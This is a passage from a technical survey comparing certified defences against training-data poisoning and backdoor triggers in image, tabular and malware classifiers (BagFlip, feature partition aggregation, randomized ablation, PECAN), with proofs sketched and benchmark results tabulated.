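4. If the attacker may add a trigger, the test input gets the same kind of noise before the model labels it. Against trigger-less attacks, it stays as it is.
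5. The defender repeats this for T models and takes a majority vote.

If the attacker may change labels, the defender flips labels too. With ρ = 1, nothing flips and the method is plain bagging. Let γ be the probability that a feature switches to one particular other value, which is 1 − ρ for two-valued features.

### Four outcomes

Zhang and colleagues explain the proof with four outcomes. The probabilities match a training set of two one-pixel images, where an attacker changes the pixel of one image and the defender then draws one image (m = 1) and flips its pixel with probability 0.2.

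| Image drawn | Pixel after the noise | Probability, clean data | Probability, poisoned data | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked | Original value | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 |
| Untouched | Kept | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Untouched | Flipped | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Attacked | Attacker's value | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 |

Suppose the leading label has 95% of the vote on clean data. As with Gaussian noise on a test input, the worst-case learner assigns the label to the outcomes with the highest ratios first, because these lose the most probability under the attack. The first row contributes 0.4 of the 0.95 on clean data but only 0.1 after the attack. The two middle rows contribute 0.5 both before and after. The last row contributes the remaining 0.05, which becomes 0.2 when divided by the row's ratio. The total after the attack is 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.8, so the label keeps its majority.

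Without flips, the attacked image would always show its original value before the attack and the attacker's value afterwards. The worst learner could then take away the half of the vote that comes from this image. This would leave the label with 0.45 of the vote, so plain bagging can't certify this prediction.

### Grouping the outcomes

A real training set has far too many outcomes to list, but the proof uses only the ratios, and many outcomes have the same ratio.

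Take any noisy sample and count the features in which it differs from the clean originals. Then count the features in which it differs from the attacker's versions, and let t be the first count minus the second. Each feature that differs contributes a factor γ to the sample's probability, or ρ if it matches, so the ratio of the clean probability to the poisoned one is

(γ/ρ)^t.

In the example, a sample that shows the attacker's value has t = 1 and a ratio of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25.

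Zhang and colleagues group the outcomes by t and by c, the number of poisoned examples in the sample. c follows a binomial distribution with m draws, each with probability r/n of picking a poisoned example. Given c, the difference t is a sum of c independent terms, one for each poisoned example drawn. A backdoor attack adds one more term for the test input. The algorithm computes the distribution of t given c by adding these terms one at a time, then multiplies it by the binomial probability of c to get the probability of each group.

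The rest works as in the four-outcome example. The defender sorts the groups by ratio, from highest to lowest, and fills them until their clean probability reaches the leading label's vote share p1. The smallest share the label can have after the attack is

(poisoned probability of the full groups) + (p1 − clean probability of the full groups) / (ratio of the partly filled group).

With two classes, a result above one half certifies the prediction against r poisoned examples. With more classes, the same method gives the largest share the runner-up could reach, and the leading class must stay above that share. A binary search finds the largest r that can be certified. The bound is tight, and the worst attack always changes the full s features in all r examples.

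### Why unchanged features cancel

A feature that the attacker leaves alone has the same value in the clean and poisoned data. Its noisy value either matches both or differs from both, so it adds the same amount to both counts and doesn't change t. It doesn't affect the probability of a group either, because the probabilities of its possible values sum to one.

Adding a thousand features that the attacker doesn't touch therefore leaves every ratio and every group probability as it was. For a given vote share, the certified radius depends on s, the noise level, m and n, but not on d. Zhang and colleagues also derive a looser bound for trigger-less attacks that shows this directly:

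r < n × ln(1/(4p1(1 − p1))) / (2ms(ρ − γ) × ln(ρ/γ)).

The certificate depends on how well a learner could tell a noisy copy of a clean example from a noisy copy of its altered version. One measure of this is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. For one altered binary feature that the noise flips with probability 0.2, the distance is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The table gives this distance for several values of s, and the largest share of poisoned examples that the exact method can certify on MNIST when m = 100 and all 1,000 models agree.

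| Changed features per example, s | Total variation distance | Largest certifiable share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 2.6% |
| 2 | 0.60 | 1.4% |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.84% |
| 8 | 0.93 | 0.70% |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.66% |

At s = 8 the two copies barely overlap, and the noise hides almost nothing from the learner. This explains why the curve for s = 8 almost coincides with the curve for unlimited changes in Zhang and colleagues' MNIST experiments. The last row shows the limit for plain bagging. With the same votes, BagFlip's certificate is never smaller than bagging's, so any loss relative to bagging must come from a difference in the votes.

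The distance is the same for one and two changed features, but it doesn't show how much more likely the attack makes some samples. With one changed feature, a sample that shows the attacker's value becomes 4 times as likely, while with two, a sample that shows both values becomes 16 times as likely. A learner that makes its few mistakes on exactly those samples looks reliable on clean data but fails under attack.

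Here the looser bound certifies only 1.6% for one changed pixel, compared with 2.6% for the tighter bound. It shrinks as 1/s without levelling off, so it falls below plain bagging's limit from s = 3 onwards.

### The cost of computing the radius

Dimension does affect the computing time. Calculating the group probabilities directly takes time exponential in m. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm reduces this to on the order of d³ + m²d² steps, with about m²d groups to sort. Some of the probabilities are too small for ordinary floating-point numbers, so the program stores them as exact fractions. To answer queries quickly, the defender precomputes a table of the radius for every possible pair of vote counts. On MNIST, computing the table took 85 hours on one CPU core, while training the 1,000 models took about 16 hours on a GPU.

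Most groups hardly matter, because a sample rarely contains many poisoned examples. The faster version drops every group in which c exceeds some limit and assumes that the leading label held all of them before the attack and none afterwards. In the four-outcome example, dropping the last row leaves 0.85 of the vote share to place and reduces the lower bound from 0.8 to 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55, so the prediction still passes, but narrowly.

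The bound drops by at most the total probability of the discarded groups under the attack, which was 0.4 in the example. In realistic cases this probability is tiny. For m = 150 and 0.5% poisoning, keeping only samples with up to six poisoned examples lowers the bound by at most 0.0000123 and makes the main steps about 625 times faster. Zhang and colleagues allowed a drop of 0.0001 in all their experiments, which reduced the time to compute the MNIST table from 85 hours to 2.

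Much of the dependence on d looks avoidable when s is small. Unchanged features cancel, so the same calculation with s features in place of d gives exactly the same group probabilities. For example, if the attacker can change one black-and-white pixel, each poisoned example in the sample moves t up or down by one, whether the image has 784 pixels or a million. The published formulas still sum over all d features. If the attacker can change every feature, s equals d, and plain bagging gives nearly the same radius for the same votes.

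### Noise on every feature

The loss of accuracy is harder to avoid. The defender doesn't know which pixel the attacker will choose, so the noise has to apply to all of them. At a flip probability of 0.2, hiding a change to one pixel means changing about 157 of the 784 pixels in every MNIST training image. On the malware dataset EMBER, which has 2,351 features, even a 5% flip probability changes about 118 of them per file.

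How much the flips reduce accuracy depends on the data. With m = 100 on MNIST, accuracy without poisoning was 94.5% for plain bagging, 93.6% with 10% flips and 90.7% with 20%. With m = 300 on EMBER, it was 82.7% for plain bagging, 79.2% with 5% flips and 78.2% with 10%. Having more features doesn't necessarily make the drop in accuracy larger, because neighbouring pixels in an image carry much of the same information and a model can often recover one from the others.

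The cancellation also suggests a way to use less noise. A feature that the attacker can't change needs no flips, because it contributes nothing to the ratio. If a defender trusted that Severi and colleagues' attacker could edit only 17 of the 2,351 malware features, the defender could flip those 17 with high probability and leave the rest unchanged. If each of the 17 had two possible values and flipped with probability 0.4, the total variation distance for eight changed features would be 0.42, lower than for one changed pixel at a flip probability of 0.2. At a flip probability of 0.5, the 17 features would carry no information, which amounts to deleting them. Zhang and colleagues leave to future work the use of uneven noise to keep important features more accurate.

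### Results against trigger-less attacks

The comparison with bagging in these 2022 experiments used the same rounded data and 1,000 models per setting. The certified accuracies below are for one changed pixel per poisoned MNIST image.

| Method | m | No poisoning | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagging | 100 | 94.5% | 66.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Bagging | 80 | 93.6% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% |
| BagFlip, 10% flips | 100 | 93.6% | 76.0% | 27.7% | 0% |
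| BagFlip, 20% flips | 100 | 90.7% | 73.9% | 46.2% | 24.2% |

At 2% poisoning, about 87% of the samples contain at least one poisoned image. Bagging has to treat all the votes from those samples as compromised, but BagFlip with 20% flips still certifies a quarter of the test images. Its certified accuracy falls to 5.1% at 2.5% poisoning, which is close to the 2.6% poisoning limit above which even a unanimous vote cannot be certified.

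BagFlip with 10% flips outperforms bagging only when the attacker poisons more than 0.19% of the images, or 114 of them. For smaller attacks, bagging does better because the accuracy lost to the random flips outweighs the stronger guarantee they provide.

The zeros for bagging at 1% are partly due to the choice of m. With m = 50, its limit would be 1.3%. Zhang and colleagues chose m = 80 to match the accuracy of BagFlip with 10% flips, but they didn't do the same for 20% flips. The table therefore doesn't show how much smaller samples could have reduced BagFlip's advantage at 1%.

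The next results are for an attacker who may change the features of each poisoned example without limit.

| Method | MNIST, 0.27% | MNIST, 0.53% | EMBER, 0.10% | EMBER, 0.20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagging | 85.5% | 61.5% | 72.9% | 0% |
| Bagging, smaller samples | 84.9% | 68.1% | 73.5% | 14.7% |
| BagFlip, less noise | 83.6% | 56.7% | 72.4% | 30.4% |
| BagFlip, more noise | 74.5% | 39.2% | 63.2% | 11.6% |

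Bagging alone outperforms bagging with feature flips on MNIST at every level of poisoning, as expected from the proof. The attacker can change so many pixels that the noise doesn't mask the changes, yet the models trained with flips still have to learn from noisy images.

EMBER is an exception at 0.20% poisoning. The noise can't have strengthened the proof there either, so it must have made the votes more one-sided. With m = 300, a certificate at this poisoning level needs a vote share above 95%. Plain bagging made no correct predictions with that share, but bagging with 5% flips did so for 30.4% of the test files. Zhang and colleagues report that the noise helped but don't explain how. It may have stopped models trained on 300 files from relying on accidental patterns, which would make them agree more often. Reducing the samples to 280 files also helped, because it lowered the required vote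 share to about 93%.

With one changed feature, the pattern on EMBER was similar to that on MNIST. At 0.20% poisoning, BagFlip with 5% flips certified 57.4% of the files, compared with 14.7% for the better of the two bagging settings. Results were also similar on CIFAR-10 and Contagio, a malware dataset with 135 features.

Randomly flipping labels doesn't help when the attacker can change only labels. Each example has one label, so a limit of one change per example doesn't restrict the attacker. Random flips also rarely turn a label with ten possible values into the one the attacker chose, so they create little overlap between the clean and poisoned data. Bagging did better than BagFlip in this test on MNIST. BagFlip did beat Rosenfeld and colleagues' label-smoothing method. Its ordinary accuracy was 89.2%, compared with less than 60%, and its certified accuracy at 500 flipped labels was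 38.9%, compared with less than 20%.

### Results against backdoor attacks

A trigger weakens the certificate much more than one additional poisoned training example, because most samples contain few or no poisoned examples but every model labels the altered test input. If features are two-valued, changing one of them can multiply the wrong label's share by as much as ρ/γ. Even with clean training data, that share must therefore start below γ/(2ρ) for the prediction to be certified. This threshold is 12.5% for 20% flips, 5.6% for 10% and 2.6% for 5%.

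Zhang and colleagues' comparison with RAB used two-class subsets of MNIST (digits 0 and 1) and CIFAR-10. The BadNets attack, which adds a small pattern to images, had already altered 10% of the training data, more than the certificates in the table cover. Poisoning levels A and B are 1.5% and 3% for MNIST, and 0.1% and 0.2% for CIFAR-10.

| Data | Method | Accuracy | Certified, trigger only | Certified, level A | Certified, level B |
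|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | RAB | 100% | 74.4% | 0% | 0% |
| MNIST | BagFlip, 20% flips | 99.6% | 98.4% | 96.5% | 84.6% |
| MNIST | BagFlip, 30% flips | 99.5% | 98.0% | 95.8% | 91.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | RAB | 73.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | BagFlip, 20% flips | 73.1% | 16.8% | 11.0% | 6.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | BagFlip, 30% flips | 71.7% | 41.0% | 34.6% | 29.2% |

The choice of attack favours BagFlip. At RAB's highest noise level in this comparison (σ = 2), a unanimous vote certifies against 24 full pixel changes across the whole training set, but an attacker who changes one pixel in 1.5% of the MNIST images makes 190 changes. However, BagFlip's backdoor guarantee is stronger than RAB's. On the CIFAR-10 subset, raising the noise lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points and more than doubled certified accuracy, so the overlap was the main limit on certified accuracy there.

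Zhang and colleagues also compared BagFlip with the method of Wang, Cao and colleagues on the digits 1 and 7, where the attacker could change one feature or label per training example. The older method had an accuracy of 98%, and its certified accuracy was 36% with a trigger alone and 0% at 0.5% poisoning. BagFlip with 5% flips had an accuracy of 97%, and its certified accuracy was 81% with a trigger alone and 60% at 0.5% poisoning. At 1% poisoning, its certified accuracy fell to 0%, while BagFlip with 10% flips had 4%.

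The older method's figures come from its original test with 100 training images, where two changes would cover one trigger pixel and one altered image, or 1% of the set. Reporting its zeros by percentage is therefore somewhat unfair to it. The gap is still large in absolute terms, since 0.5% of BagFlip's training set is 65 images. The older method's table also grows with the whole training set, so it would need 8,000 terabytes for all of MNIST, whereas BagFlip's calculation grows with the sample size m.

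BagFlip failed on the full CIFAR-10 and EMBER datasets, with certified radii of almost zero. On CIFAR-10, it couldn't certify a single prediction even with clean training data. The noise level alone can account for this. If a four-valued feature has a 5% chance of flipping, it switches to the attacker's value only 1.7% of the time, so a certificate requires the wrong label's share to be below 0.9%. A unanimous vote of 1,000 models can show only that the share is below 1.8%, because the permitted error is spread over 10,000 test images and ten classes. Getting under 0.9% would take about 2,100 unanimous models. On EMBER with 5% flips, a certificate is possible only if at most two of the 1,000 models disagree.

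The same arithmetic limits the size of the trigger. With 20% flips and 1,000 models on MNIST, BagFlip can't certify any prediction against a trigger of three or more pixels, even if the attacker hasn't changed the training data. A noisy test image contains all three of the attacker's pixel values 0.8% of the time before the attack and 51% of the time afterwards, and a unanimous vote doesn't exclude the possibility that every model fails on exactly those images.

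### Later comparisons

*PECAN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023), by the same researchers, outperforms BagFlip in most of their own tests. It divides the training data into fixed parts, as in partition aggregation, and uses a separate proof to check whether a trigger could change each model's label. It needs no noise on the training data.

Against changes to one feature, PECAN had higher certified accuracy than BagFlip on CIFAR-10 and EMBER at every poisoning level tested, with similar ordinary accuracy. Zhang and colleagues attribute BagFlip's lower certified accuracy to its flip probability, which they set to 20% on MNIST but had to reduce to 5% on the other two datasets to keep the models accurate. PECAN also computes each radius with a simple formula, while BagFlip's table for MNIST took 8 hours to compute in this comparison.

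The MNIST results depend on which networks the methods use. When both used simple fully connected networks, PECAN with 3,000 parts was ahead at every poisoning level. When BagFlip used the convolutional networks from its original paper, which suit images better, PECAN was ahead only up to 0.63% poisoning. Between 0.98% and 1.63%, BagFlip still certified some images, while PECAN certified none. Part of this gap arises because PECAN counts an altered image as two changes and BagFlip counts it as one.

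PECAN's certificates hold with certainty, and its models can label any number of test inputs. BagFlip's error allowance covers a fixed number of predictions, after which the defender has to train a new set of models.

Work from 2026 has not replaced these comparisons. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* describes earlier joint certificates, including BagFlip, as limited to specific attacks and discrete features, but doesn't test against BagFlip. Certificates might also improve by using knowledge of the learner, which BagFlip treats as a black box. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses such knowledge for partition aggregation and gets much larger certificates, but only for flipped labels and very wide networks. With robust base models, splitting the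 training data into a few large parts gave stronger guarantees than splitting it into many small ones.

### When the noise is worth adding

Adding flips to bagging helps when the attacker changes very few features in each of many examples and the models can still learn with perhaps a tenth or a fifth of the features flipped. MNIST with one changed pixel per image meets both conditions. For attacks well within bagging's limit, plain bagging is simpler and usually more accurate, and its certificate covers any change to the poisoned examples. On MNIST, plain bagging also certifies more than bagging with 20% flips once the attacker can change eight or more pixels per image.

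Severi and colleagues' malware pattern changes eight features, so moderate flips across all 2,351 would add little to bagging's certificate against it. Adding noise makes more sense if the defender knows which few features an attacker can change, because the others can then be left without noise. Plain bagging gives no guarantee when the test input is changed, so it can't certify against backdoor attacks. The alternatives to BagFlip for those attacks are methods such as PECAN, and BagFlip's remaining advantage is against heavy poisoning with triggers of one or two features.

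## Ensembles that divide the features

Levine and Feizi's partition aggregation divides the training examples among the base models, which keeps each poisoned example away from most of them. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) divides the features instead. In its method, feature partition aggregation, every base model trains on all the examples but sees only its own share of the features. An attacker who alters one feature can therefore change at most one vote, even by altering it in every training example and in the test input.

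In *Feature Partitioning for Robust Tree Ensembles and their Certification in Adversarial Scenarios* (2020), Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues had already trained models on separate groups of features, but only to withstand changes to the test input.

### From the lead to a number of features

1. The defender divides the d features into T groups that don't overlap.
2. The defender trains one model on each group, using all n examples and their labels.
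3. Each model labels the test input from its own features, and the most frequent label wins.

Each feature belongs to one group, so altering k features changes at most k votes. The certified number of features is therefore half the lead, with the same rounding and tie rule as in partition aggregation. A feature altered in both the training data and the test input counts once.

Suppose 115 models vote on a CIFAR-10 image, with 70 votes for the leading label, 28 for the runner-up and 17 for other labels. With a lead of 42 votes, the certificate covers 21 features if ties go to the leading label. Hammoudeh and Lowd count a pixel with its three colour values as one feature, so d is 1,024. An attacker could therefore change the same 21 pixels in the test image and in all 50,000 training images, or 1,050,000 training pixels, without changing the prediction.

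The proof requires that no feature influence a model outside its group. If the defender divided every pixel by the image's total brightness, for example, one altered pixel could affect all the models. The basic method also assumes that the attacker can't change labels or add examples, because every model trains on all the examples and their labels. The certificate doesn't cover a faint change to every pixel, because that alters every model's input.

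### Hiding most of the features

The main alternative is randomized ablation. Levine and Feizi designed it only for changes to the test input (*Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, 2019). The defender makes many copies of the input, keeps q randomly chosen features in each and replaces the rest with a "hidden" marker. A single model labels all the copies, and the most frequent label becomes the prediction.

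Suppose the attacker alters s features. The first kept feature avoids them with probability 1 − s/d, the second with probability 1 − s/(d − 1), and so on. When q is much smaller than d, the chance that a copy avoids all of them is about

(1 − s/d)^q.

Only the votes of the other copies can change, so bagging's condition applies with features in place of examples. The prediction is safe if

(1 − s/d)^q > 1 − (p1 − p2)/2.

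Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that the exact version is tight.

With unanimous votes, s can be at most about 0.69d/q, so at a fixed q the certified count grows in proportion to d and the certified fraction stays the same. The table gives exact counts for two image sizes, one with 64 times as many pixels as the other.

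| Image | d | Kept pixels, q | Certified, unanimous vote | Certified, 90% to 10% vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 by 28 | 784 | 45 | 11 | 8 |
| 224 by 224 | 50,176 | 45 | 766 | 566 |
| 224 by 224 | 50,176 | 1,000 | 34 | 25 |

The second row is realistic only if 45 pixels are enough to classify a large photograph. In Levine and Feizi's ablation experiments, keeping 45 pixels gave 96.7% accuracy on MNIST and a median certificate of 8 pixels. On ImageNet, keeping 500 pixels gave only 52.8% accuracy and a median certificate of zero. The best ImageNet median was 16 pixels, from keeping 1,000. From MNIST to ImageNet, d grew 64-fold and q grew 22-fold, so the larger q offset much of the gain from the larger d. Misclassified images lowered the ImageNet median further. Among the 61% of images with a certificate for the correct label, the median was 33 pixels, one below the maximum for q = 1,000.

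A larger certified count isn't always a stronger guarantee. If the defender copies each pixel into a two-by-two block, d quadruples and 45 pixels remain about as informative as before, so the certified count roughly quadruples. But the attacker now has to alter four pixels to do what altering one used to do. The guarantee does get stronger if the new features are separate measurements and the attacker can still alter only a fixed number of them.

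The growth also disappears if the defender keeps a fixed proportion of the features. Keeping 10% limits the certificate to six features whatever d is, since 0.9^7 is below one half. *AdaptDel* (2025) addresses a similar problem in text by adjusting the proportion it deletes for each input. Its certified radii followed text length more closely, and the mean radius rose by more than 50% on average.

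Hiding features (ablation) works better than replacing them with random values, because the model can distinguish hidden features from real ones. In Levine and Feizi's comparison, the median certificate was 8 pixels with ablation and 4 with random replacement on MNIST, and 16 and 1 respectively on ImageNet. BagFlip's random flips have the same disadvantage as random replacement.

### Feature groups against ablation

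Hammoudeh and Lowd tested both methods on images and on two tables of mixed data. The Weather task is to predict a temperature to within 3°C, and the Ames task is to predict a house price to within 15%. For both tasks, the ensemble returns the median of its models' predictions. The median stays below an upper limit if most of the predictions do, so checking each limit amounts to a vote between two labels.

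The table shows the setting with the best median certificate for each method. A median certificate of r features means that at least half of all test inputs were predicted correctly and had a certificate for r features. The image results for feature groups use a run-off election, and the ablation results use Jia and colleagues' tight certificate.

| Data | d | Method | Accuracy | Median certified features | Time per prediction |
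|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 115 feature groups | 62.4% | 13 | 7.3 ms |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | Ablation, 15 kept | 64.7% | 10 | 5.4 s |
| MNIST | 784 | 60 feature groups | 87.2% | 12 | 2.9 ms |
| MNIST | 784 | Ablation, 25 kept | 93.1% | 10 | 0.68 s |
| Weather | 128 | 21 feature groups | 76.1% | 4 | 0.10 ms |
| Weather | 128 | Ablation, 45 kept | 75.2% | 1 | 0.31 s |
| Ames | 352 | 21 feature groups | 65.5% | 3 | 0.35 ms |
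| Ames | 352 | Ablation, 60 kept | 67.2% | 1 | 0.38 s |

The ensemble certifies robustness to changes in more features than ablation does, and its certificates also cover changes to the training data and hold with certainty. Certification is 235 to 3,134 times faster, because the ensemble runs each of its models once per input while ablation labels 100,000 copies of each input. Training on images is about 10 times slower at these settings.

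The run-off matters on MNIST, where the best median for feature groups with a plain majority vote was 9 pixels, one fewer than for ablation. On the two tabular datasets, part of the feature groups' advantage comes from using decision trees. Ablation had to use linear models because decision trees don't work with hidden features. When both methods used linear models, the feature groups still certified 3 features on Weather and 2 on Ames.

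For the same vote shares and number of features per model, ablation's formula always certifies at least as many features as half the lead. With unanimous votes, the limits are about 0.69d/q for ablation and 0.5d/q for half the lead. Apart from the run-off, the advantage of feature groups must therefore come from better votes. One likely reason is that each model specialises in a fixed set of features, while ablation needs one model that can handle any random set. On CIFAR-10, 25 groups of about 41 pixels reached 78.7% accuracy, compared with 72.8% for ablation with 50 kept pixels.

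### One compromised column or many altered rows

The feature-flipping attack F_s lets the attacker choose different features in each poisoned example. Hammoudeh and Lowd's attacker must use the same features throughout but can alter them in every example, so neither guarantee implies the other.

On MNIST with 60 feature groups, a certificate for 12 features holds even if the attacker changes the same 12 pixels in all 60,000 images. BagFlip's certificate for one changed pixel per image covers at most 2.6% of the images. But an F_1 attacker who changes a different pixel in each of 60 images can affect all 60 models. In the worst case, the 12-feature certificate covers only 12 such images, whereas bagging can cover up to 393 images altered in any way.

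Hammoudeh and Lowd describe their method as the first to provide substantial certificates against changes to the training data, the test input or both. BagFlip had already covered changes to both, though for an F_s attacker.

Their attack model suits a network of sensors in which each sensor measures one feature, because a compromised sensor can corrupt its reading in every example. It also suits vertical federated learning, which *PRIVEE* (Madabushi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes as joint training by organisations that share users but hold different features. F_s fits data from many contributors better, when an attacker controls some of the submissions and can make a few different edits to each.

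An organisation usually supplies many features. If the defender spreads one supplier's 40 features across 40 groups, corrupting that supplier can change 40 votes. The proof allows any grouping, so the defender can put all of a supplier's features in one group. The certificate is then measured in suppliers, regardless of how many features each provides. This requires enough suppliers for a useful vote, and for most suppliers, the features from that supplier alone must be enough to predict the label.

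Severi and colleagues' malware attack set the same eight features in every poisoned record and in the malware it was meant to hide. Feature partition aggregation would count this as eight altered features, whether the attacker poisoned 1% of the records or all of them, and a lead of 17 votes would be enough for a certificate. The certificate compares the poisoned training set with the same files without the pattern, so it doesn't cover the effect of adding those files. Hammoudeh and Lowd didn't test malware data, so it isn't clear how accurate the models would be if each used only a small share of the 2,351 features.

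### When a few features carry most of the information

If only one feature predicts the label, only one of the T models learns anything useful, and the others outvote it. No other defence could do much better, because an attacker who controls that feature controls all the information about the label.

A poor grouping can also lose robustness that the data allow. Suppose there are 50 pairs of two-valued features, and the two values in each pair match if and only if the label is 1. A majority vote with one model per pair would withstand 24 altered features. If the defender instead puts the two features of every pair in different groups, each model sees only features that reveal nothing about the label without their partners, so it can only guess.

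On images, the central pixels tend to be the most informative, and neighbouring pixels repeat much of the same information. Hammoudeh and Lowd found that giving each model one compact patch worked very poorly. Spacing each model's pixels evenly across the image worked best, and on CIFAR-10 with 25 models it raised certified accuracy by up to 15.6 percentage points compared with random groups.

Overlapping groups, as in finite aggregation, raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 3.5 points over random groups with T = 25, but by only 0.6 with T = 115. The number of features limits how finely the defender can divide them, and most datasets have far fewer features than training examples. Evenly spaced groups without overlap usually did better on CIFAR-10 than overlapping ones.

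On the Ames data, accuracy fell when the groups became too small. A single model with all 352 features predicted 88.1% of the prices to within 15%, compared with 65.5% for 21 groups and 33.5% for 101 groups. Always guessing the median training price is right 31.4% of the time, and no change to the features can affect that guess.

The certified number of features therefore grows with d under the same condition as for ablation. If a model needs q features to predict well, the defender can form about d/q groups and certify at most about d/(2q) features. If the new features are uninformative, each model needs a larger group to get the same information, so the number of useful groups doesn't grow.

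### Dividing examples and features together

To cover changed labels as well, Hammoudeh and Lowd propose dividing the examples among the same T models. Each model then trains on one group of features in one group of examples, so a changed label affects only one model. They prove a certificate equal to half the lead, counting changed features and labels together in any mix, but report no experiments with this version.

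Each model gets only about 1/T² of the table. With T = 50 on CIFAR-10, that is 1,000 images with about 20 pixels each. In a second version, each model gets its share of the features from all the examples but only its share of the labels, so most of its training data is unlabelled.

The published rule for dividing the examples assigns each one according to its features and label, so an attacker who alters one feature in every example could move examples between many models and change many votes. The proof requires a rule that the attacker can't influence, such as assigning examples by a fixed record number.

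A similar trade-off arises in recent work on graphs. In a citation network, for example, each paper is both an item to classify and part of the input for classifying the papers linked to it. *AGNNCert* (2025) divides a test graph into subgraphs, combines a classifier's predictions on them by voting, and certifies the result against arbitrary changes to the test graph. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) trains a separate model on each subgraph, so its certificate covers poisoned training graphs.

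*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) divides the labels and the links together. Both are so sparse that the defender can typically use only about 10 parts, even with methods that fill in missing labels and predict missing links. With 10 parts, even a unanimous vote certifies robustness to at most five changes, and the paper concludes that this limit rules out meaningful joint guarantees.

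## Joining separate guarantees for training data and test input

Dividing both the examples and the features among the same models leaves each model with very little data. A defender can instead use one method to limit the influence of poisoned training examples and another for a trigger in the test input, then combine their guarantees with a joint proof. RAB has to add noise to all n × d training features, but in a joint defence the training method can count poisoned examples as a voting ensemble does, so only the d features of the test input need protection against small changes. This gives the same strong kind of backdoor guarantee as BagFlip.

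### Checking each model before counting its vote

PECAN, the 2023 method by Zhang and colleagues, adds one step to partition aggregation. For each model, the defender tries to prove that no allowed trigger could change the model's label for the test input. The most frequent label is still the prediction, but the defender computes the radius as if the attacker controlled every model without such a proof.

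Let N1 be the number of models that vote for the leading label and pass the check, N2 the number that vote for the runner-up and pass, and N3 the number that fail. The certified radius is (N1 − N2 − N3)/2 insertions or removals, rounded down, with the usual adjustment for ties. At worst, the trigger makes all N3 failing models vote for the runner-up, and each poisoned example moves one vote from the leader to the runner-up. A model that passed the check keeps its vote if its training data was not poisoned, because it is the same model that the defender checked.

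Suppose 80 of 100 models vote for the leading label, of which 70 pass; 12 vote for the runner-up, of which 8 pass; and 8 vote for other labels, of which 5 pass. Then N1 is 70, N2 is 8, and N3, the number of models that don't pass, is 17, so the radius is 22. Without a trigger, partition aggregation would certify a radius of 34 or 33, depending on how ties are broken. If N3 is larger than N1 − N2, there is no certificate even for clean training data.

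The published rule can give too large a radius when there are more than two labels, because it picks the runner-up by total votes, including votes that failed the check. Suppose 60 models vote for the leader and pass, 21 vote for the runner-up and all fail, and 19 vote for a third label and all pass. The rule gives a radius of 19 poisoned examples. But a trigger could move the 21 failing votes to the third label, for a total of 40, and 11 poisoned examples would then put that label ahead by 51 to 49. Comparing the leader with whichever rival has the most passing votes would fix this.

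Zhang and colleagues mostly use CROWN-IBP for this check. It computes lower and upper bounds on the values in each layer of the network over all allowed test inputs. The effect of dimension depends on the norm, as it does with Gaussian noise. A neuron in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the d features. If the features lie between 0 and 1 and the attacker can change s of them, the sum moves by at most the total absolute value of the s largest weights, whatever d is. If the attacker can move every feature by e, the sum can move by e times the total absolute value of all the weights. This shift grows as √d if the weights are equal in size and their l2 norm is fixed.

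CROWN-IBP works only with simple networks. A stronger method took 42 minutes to check a hundred larger networks on one photograph from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

### PECAN against the malware attack

Zhang and colleagues tested PECAN on the EMBER malware data with a version of Severi and colleagues' attack that changed three features in 600 training files, or 0.1% of the total. They split the training data into 3,000 parts of about 200 files each and trained a model on each part. Each altered file counts as one removal and one insertion, so the guarantee has to cover 1,200 changes. This requires at least 2,700 models to vote for the same label and pass the check.

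| Defence | Triggered malware, wrong label | Triggered malware, correct | Triggered malware, no certificate | Clean files, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 32.8% | – | 98.4% |
| Partition aggregation | 33.9% | 41.9% | 24.2% | 79.1% |
| CROWN-IBP on one model | 6.6% | 28.9% | 64.5% | 62.0% |
| PECAN | 2.2% | 29.5% | 68.4% | 42.4% |
| Feature partition aggregation | 0.7% | 34.3% | 65.0% | 76.4% |

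For the certified defences, the "wrong" and "correct" columns count only certified predictions. This accounts for most of PECAN's loss of accuracy on clean files. The ensemble was right on 89.2% of clean files when uncertified predictions were counted too.

The last row shows that feature groups can work on malware data, which Hammoudeh and Lowd hadn't tested. With 8 groups, their method did better than PECAN against one fixed trigger. When the attacker used three different triggers of three features each, their method had to cover nine features, and it certified the correct label for only 13.1% of triggered malware, compared with 36.7% for PECAN.

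PECAN also worked against larger triggers. On a two-class subset of CIFAR-10, an 8-by-8 patch planted in 0.2% of the training images fooled the undefended model 95.5% of the time. PECAN, using a checking method designed for patches, gave a wrong certified label to 0.9% of the triggered images, but had no certificate for 77.3% of them. On clean images, its certified accuracy was 69.6%, while the ordinary accuracy of an undefended model was 89.7%.

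### Differential privacy and the privacy profile

PECAN needs a yes-or-no result from each model. Differential privacy can combine random steps that an attack can influence to different degrees. Researchers developed it to protect people whose records are in a dataset, by ensuring that one record has little effect on the distribution of an algorithm's outputs. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) points out that the same property limits a poisoned record's influence.

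Let X be the original data and X′ a version that the attacker could make. A random algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set B of possible outputs and every such pair in either order,

P(output in B, given X′) ≤ e^ε × P(output in B, given X) + δ.

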